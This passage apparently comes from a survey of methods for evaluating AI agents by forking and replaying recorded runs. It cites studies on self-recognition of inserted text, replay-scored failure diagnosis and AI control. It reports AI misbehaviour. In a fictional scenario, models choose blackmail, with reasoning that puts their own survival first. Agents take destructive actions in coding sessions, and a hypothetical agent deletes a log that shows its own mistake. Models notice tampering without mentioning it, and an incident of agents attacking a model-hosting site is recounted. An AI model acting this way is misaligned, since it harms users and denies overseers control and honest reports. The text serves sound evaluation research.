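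Their results on harmless coding tasks show why a comparison group matters. In one version of the question, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding runs by other models, but also most of its own successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and said it remembered the whole thought process. Some answers depended on hidden tags that the evaluation software had added to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. The software's viewer didn't show these tags, but Opus 4.5 received them, and removing them changed how often it disowned chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore inspect the exact text sent to the model.

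The researchers also used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, to separate recognition of inserted text from disapproval of it. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way seven times, and inserted text arguing for the opposite answer. When asked, Opus 4.5 recognized 34% of the insertions into its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of its answer and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It never denied writing its own unaltered text.

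Models often returned to their usual answer without recognizing the insertion. Opus 4.5 rejected the inserted reasoning 87% of the time on questions about ethics and AI alignment, compared with 49% on trivial questions, but its ability to recognize the insertion fell almost to chance. A low rate of continued sabotage could therefore come from a model's ordinary dispositions, even if the model doesn't suspect that someone else wrote the text. It is unknown whether this explains Opus 4.7's rate of zero.

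Models also seldom mention that a turn isn't their own unless asked. In a further experiment with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary conversations. Several models could identify the replacement well above chance, but when simply told to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it. A model may therefore notice a replacement without saying so, just as it may notice that it is being tested without saying so.

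The agent's ability to recognize text it didn't write is a source of error when that text stands in for something the agent might have done itself. In a real handover, the earlier text does come from another model, so recognizing it is part of the behavior the evaluator wants to measure.

### Comparing own and borrowed prefixes

The most direct check is to run the same agent from its own prefixes and from another agent's. Anthropic did this to study destructive actions in coding, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. It collected internal sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had taken a destructive action, cut each session just before that action, and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive from both sets of prefixes.

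This design also deals with the bias from choosing prefixes by how the run ended. Here, that bias makes the model that produced the sessions look worse than one that only takes over. Mythos Preview came out ahead even on sessions chosen for its own failures. Some of those sessions came from earlier versions of the model that behaved more recklessly, which makes the evidence a little weaker.

An agent's own history can mislead it as well. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the new goal at once, although it had adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift in the takeover test. The instructions also differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who produced the history.

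A cleaner comparison would change only the wording of the borrowed history and keep the actions, results and files the same. The agent could rewrite the history in its own style, and the evaluator could compare continuations from both versions. Wang and colleagues found that such imitation can work. When Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text after seeing five of its normal answers, its recognition rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for the beginnings of answers. If the continuation rate stayed the same after such a rewrite, style would probably not be distorting the result, but the history could still contain choices the agent would never make.

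## Judging one recorded run against its continuations

When the agent itself produced the history, continuations can also help explain a run that has already ended. Suppose the coding agent failed at step 60, and the evaluator forks the run at step 30. If 18 of 20 continuations also fail, the failure was typical of that state, and its cause probably lies in the first 30 steps, the task or the agent's general ability. If only 2 of 20 fail, the failure was unusual for that state, and whatever decided it happened after step 30.

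If the endings have scores, the evaluator can calculate a probability for this comparison. If nobody looked at the recorded ending before choosing the run, its score is one more draw from the same distribution as the 20 new ones. Each of the 21 scores is then equally likely to be the lowest, so the recorded score would be the lowest by chance 1 time in 21, or 4.8%.

This calculation doesn't hold if someone picked the run because it went badly. If every run has a 5% chance of failing from step 30, about 50 of 1,000 will fail by chance, and each failure will look unusual for its state.

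To find where a run went wrong, the evaluator can fork it again at later steps. A success share of 0.85 at step 45 and 0.20 at step 52 would mean the fall happened between those steps. The cause may be the agent's action or the environment's response. The chance of success is V(h) before the agent acts, V(h, u) after it takes action u, and V(h, u, o) after the environment returns result o. Suppose V(h) is 0.70 and the agent runs the tests, which raises the chance to 0.90, but the test server is down and the chance drops to 0.40. A fork after the result shows a fall of 30 percentage points, even though the action was good. The evaluator can separate the two effects by repeating the action from the earlier state and letting the environment respond anew.

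In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often recorded endings recur. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three systems of cooperating language-model agents, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They then repeated 54 successful runs three times each from the start, with the same settings and a temperature of 0. Of these 162 repeats, 85 failed, so the successes recurred only about half the time, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Up to three new attempts rescued only 6.9% of the original failures, so most of those failures were typical of their tasks.

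The same failure recurred in 68% of full reruns and in 81% of continuations from a restored prefix. Restoring the prefix raised the recurrence rate by about 10 percentage points when the prefix contained two or three recorded events, and by 26 points when it contained nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 judgments showed that it had wrongly rejected at least five real repeats. The result also depends on how narrowly the evaluator defines "the same failure".

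### Two forks from the same state

To test whether a particular action mattered, the evaluator can fork the run just before it and compare two sets of continuations. One set begins with the original action and the other with a replacement. If V₁ and V₂ are the two chances of success and each set has n continuations, the difference between the observed shares has a standard error of

√((V₁(1 − V₁) + V₂(1 − V₂))/n).

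With 20 continuations on each side and both chances near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, as in the earlier comparison of steps 30 and 31. The observed difference therefore has to be about 30 points before a 95% interval excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, you need nearly 100 continuations on each side.

Estimating the gain from a different action requires new continuations from the original action too. Suppose the coding agent submitted its fix untested and failed, and 18 of 20 continuations succeed when it runs the tests instead. An untested fix succeeds half the time, so testing raises the success rate by about 40 percentage points, not the 90 points found by comparing with the single recorded failure. The gain over letting the agent choose freely is only 20 points, because V(h) = 0.70 already includes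 the runs in which it decides to test.

An evaluator who compares actions at all 60 steps of a run, using a 5% significance threshold, will find about three "significant" differences by chance even if no action mattered. Any step that stands out therefore needs a second comparison with new samples.

A replacement that the agent would hardly ever choose can also be misleading. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied this in the written reasoning of language models. In one fictional scenario, a model learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings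 that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If the same is true of actions, it is safer to choose the replacement from several next actions sampled from the agent.

Success after a change doesn't prove that the change fixed the original problem. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to say how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather records, but in one plain rerun they answered 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted it.

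### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well language models diagnose failures. The diagnosing model receives the full record of a failed run and is told that the run failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the environment to the moment before that step and runs five continuations with the original agent after the replacement action, and five after the original action as a control. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

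The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. They pay compensation for late deliveries, carry out product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks include traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. A program checks the final state, down to the cent for refunds. The simulation is deterministic, so the software can replay the recorded actions and confirm that every result matches the record. The software also removes or shortens free text in the replacement action, to keep the diagnosing model from sending advice to the agent.

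Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were typical of their state. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and at most one of five continuations from just before its first irreversible action could succeed. This left 62 runs with an average of 66 steps. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced no suitable failures in 210 first attempts at late-delivery tasks. It failed three tasks repeatedly, but three or four of five continuations succeeded for each, so those recorded failures were probably unlucky.

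Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 diagnosing models, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku scored 47.4, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at diagnosis. In five of the 62 runs, no model's correction worked.

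Another control chose a step at random and repeated the original action there. Its score was −0.6, close to the expected zero, but 27.7% of its continuations succeeded. A score based only on successful replays would therefore have rewarded a "diagnosis" that changed nothing. Repeating the original action at the steps Grok 4.7 chose led to success only about 4.5% of the time. The rate is higher for random steps because they often come before the mistake, so the agent gets another chance to avoid it. When a good diagnosis picks the mistake itself, the control repeats that mistake.

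Canale and Soulis also tested whether always correcting the last step would be enough, because in earlier work they cite, naming the last step matched the human or model label in 67 to 96% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose which step to correct, but 28.1 when it had to correct the last one.

One late-delivery run shows how much the choice of step and action matters. It had 44 steps, and the only problem the checker found was a missing or incomplete email to the customer.

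| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 43 | A different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 43 | A different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One | 42 | A larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With the original refund at step 42, three of five continuations succeeded because the agent wrote a new email each time. So it isn't clear that the recorded failure was typical of the state before the email, even though the run had passed the earlier selection. The larger refund probably made success impossible, since the original amount was right and the agent cannot reverse a refund. But with five continuations for each refund amount, the standard error for a single run can be as high as 32 points. The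 benchmark's averages are more reliable because they combine 62 runs.

Replacing a step can make a run succeed even if the failure began at a different step. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could make the run succeed. Their score measures whether a correction works, so explaining why the agent skipped the policy would require other evidence.

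A run is also easier to correct once its failure is known. In a second test, models were shown the same runs without the outcomes and could replace one action just before it took irreversible effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points on the 62 failures. Three other models showed no significant change.

These results come from one simulated environment, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. The selection also favors large gains, because among ordinary failures more runs would have succeeded with the original action, which leaves less room for a correction to help.

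### How often the choice of action matters

A diagnosing model searches for the step where a change would help most, but at many steps a different action does not change the ending. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in RoboCasa, a household robot simulator that can restart from a saved state. The robot used Cosmos Policy, a model that generates actions together with a predicted image of the result.

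Researchers saved 48 states from 12 runs on four tasks and sampled 16 candidate action sequences in each state. For every candidate, they restored the state, executed its first 16 actions and let the same model finish the run, which gave 768 continuations. All 16 continuations succeeded in 32 states, all 16 failed in 10, and the other six states had mixed outcomes. Choosing a candidate at random would succeed 68.9% of the time, while choosing the best one with hindsight would succeed 79.2%.

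All six mixed states came from three runs, so the 12.5% share is rough. In a second test, with 64 states spread over early, middle and late parts of different runs, 13 had mixed outcomes. The robot executed 32 actions from each candidate in that test, and the success rate was 50.2% when the candidate was chosen at random and 59.4% when the best one was chosen.

The gain from choosing with hindsight may be partly luck, because each candidate had only one continuation. In the six mixed states, 17 of 96 continuations succeeded. If every candidate had the same 17.7% chance of success and the endings were independent, at least one of the 16 in a state would still succeed 96% of the time. The hindsight figure could therefore be almost the same even if no candidate was better than another. Yuan and colleagues used the same random seeds for the later decisions of every candidate, but a slight difference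 in the robot's position could still change the ending. Running several continuations of each candidate with different seeds would show which actions are reliably better.

Restarts need checking even in a simulator. Checksums of the restored states matched for every candidate, and when the researchers repeated one continuation four times, they got the same actions and ending. But when they reran the software later, some checksums of the controller and random-number state differed. They found errors in how the software computed these checksums, but could not confirm that the errors explained every difference.

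### Rare actions and intent

To investigate misconduct rather than failure, the evaluator can compare the recorded action with fresh samples. Suppose the coding agent deleted a log containing evidence of its own mistake. The evaluator samples the next action 50 times from the same prefix, and none of the samples deletes the log. The action's probability is then below about 5.8% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). Researchers in AI control, which studies how to use AI agents safely even if they may be working against their users, have proposed using extra samples as evidence against suspicious agents.

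A rare action is weak evidence of intent because agents take so many steps. If ordinary behavior includes an odd action in 1% of steps, 10,000 steps will contain about 100 innocent odd actions. If the same record also contains one equally rare act of deliberate misconduct, only about 1 in 101 odd actions is misconduct. Investigators also tend to examine an action because it looks odd, so its absence from 50 new samples should not surprise them.

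How rare an action is also depends on how the evaluator describes it. The agent might almost never repeat the exact recorded command, yet delete some log file in a fifth of the samples. The evaluator should decide what counts as the same action before drawing the samples.

An action that recurs in most samples is typical of the agent in that state, but it isn't necessarily innocent. If the agent deletes the log in 48 of 50 samples, it may be doing routine cleanup, or it may be reliably hiding its mistakes.

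Two forks can provide better evidence if they differ in a possible reason for the action. The evaluator could remove the evidence of the mistake from the log in one fork and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent deletes the log in 60% of the unchanged continuations but only 10% of the changed ones, the evidence of the mistake influences its decision. This rules out the explanation that the agent is cleaning up regardless of what the log contains. It doesn't prove an intent to deceive, and the agent may notice flaws in the edited history.

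The agent's stated reasons need the same kind of test. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences that gave self-preservation as the reason, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," were the easiest to remove without the idea returning later, and removing them had very little effect on the final decision. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the self-preservation sentences may justify the decision after the fact, but do not take this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect its internal computation.

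### Access to the original model

All these comparisons require the original model and settings, because V(h) depends on both. A newer version of the model could make a typical action look rare, or the reverse. Canale and Soulis note that providers can change the models they serve, whereas an evaluator can keep a fixed copy of a model whose parameters are public.

Sometimes the original model is not available. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore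 could not generate new continuations from those agents' records to see how often the same model would join the attack again.
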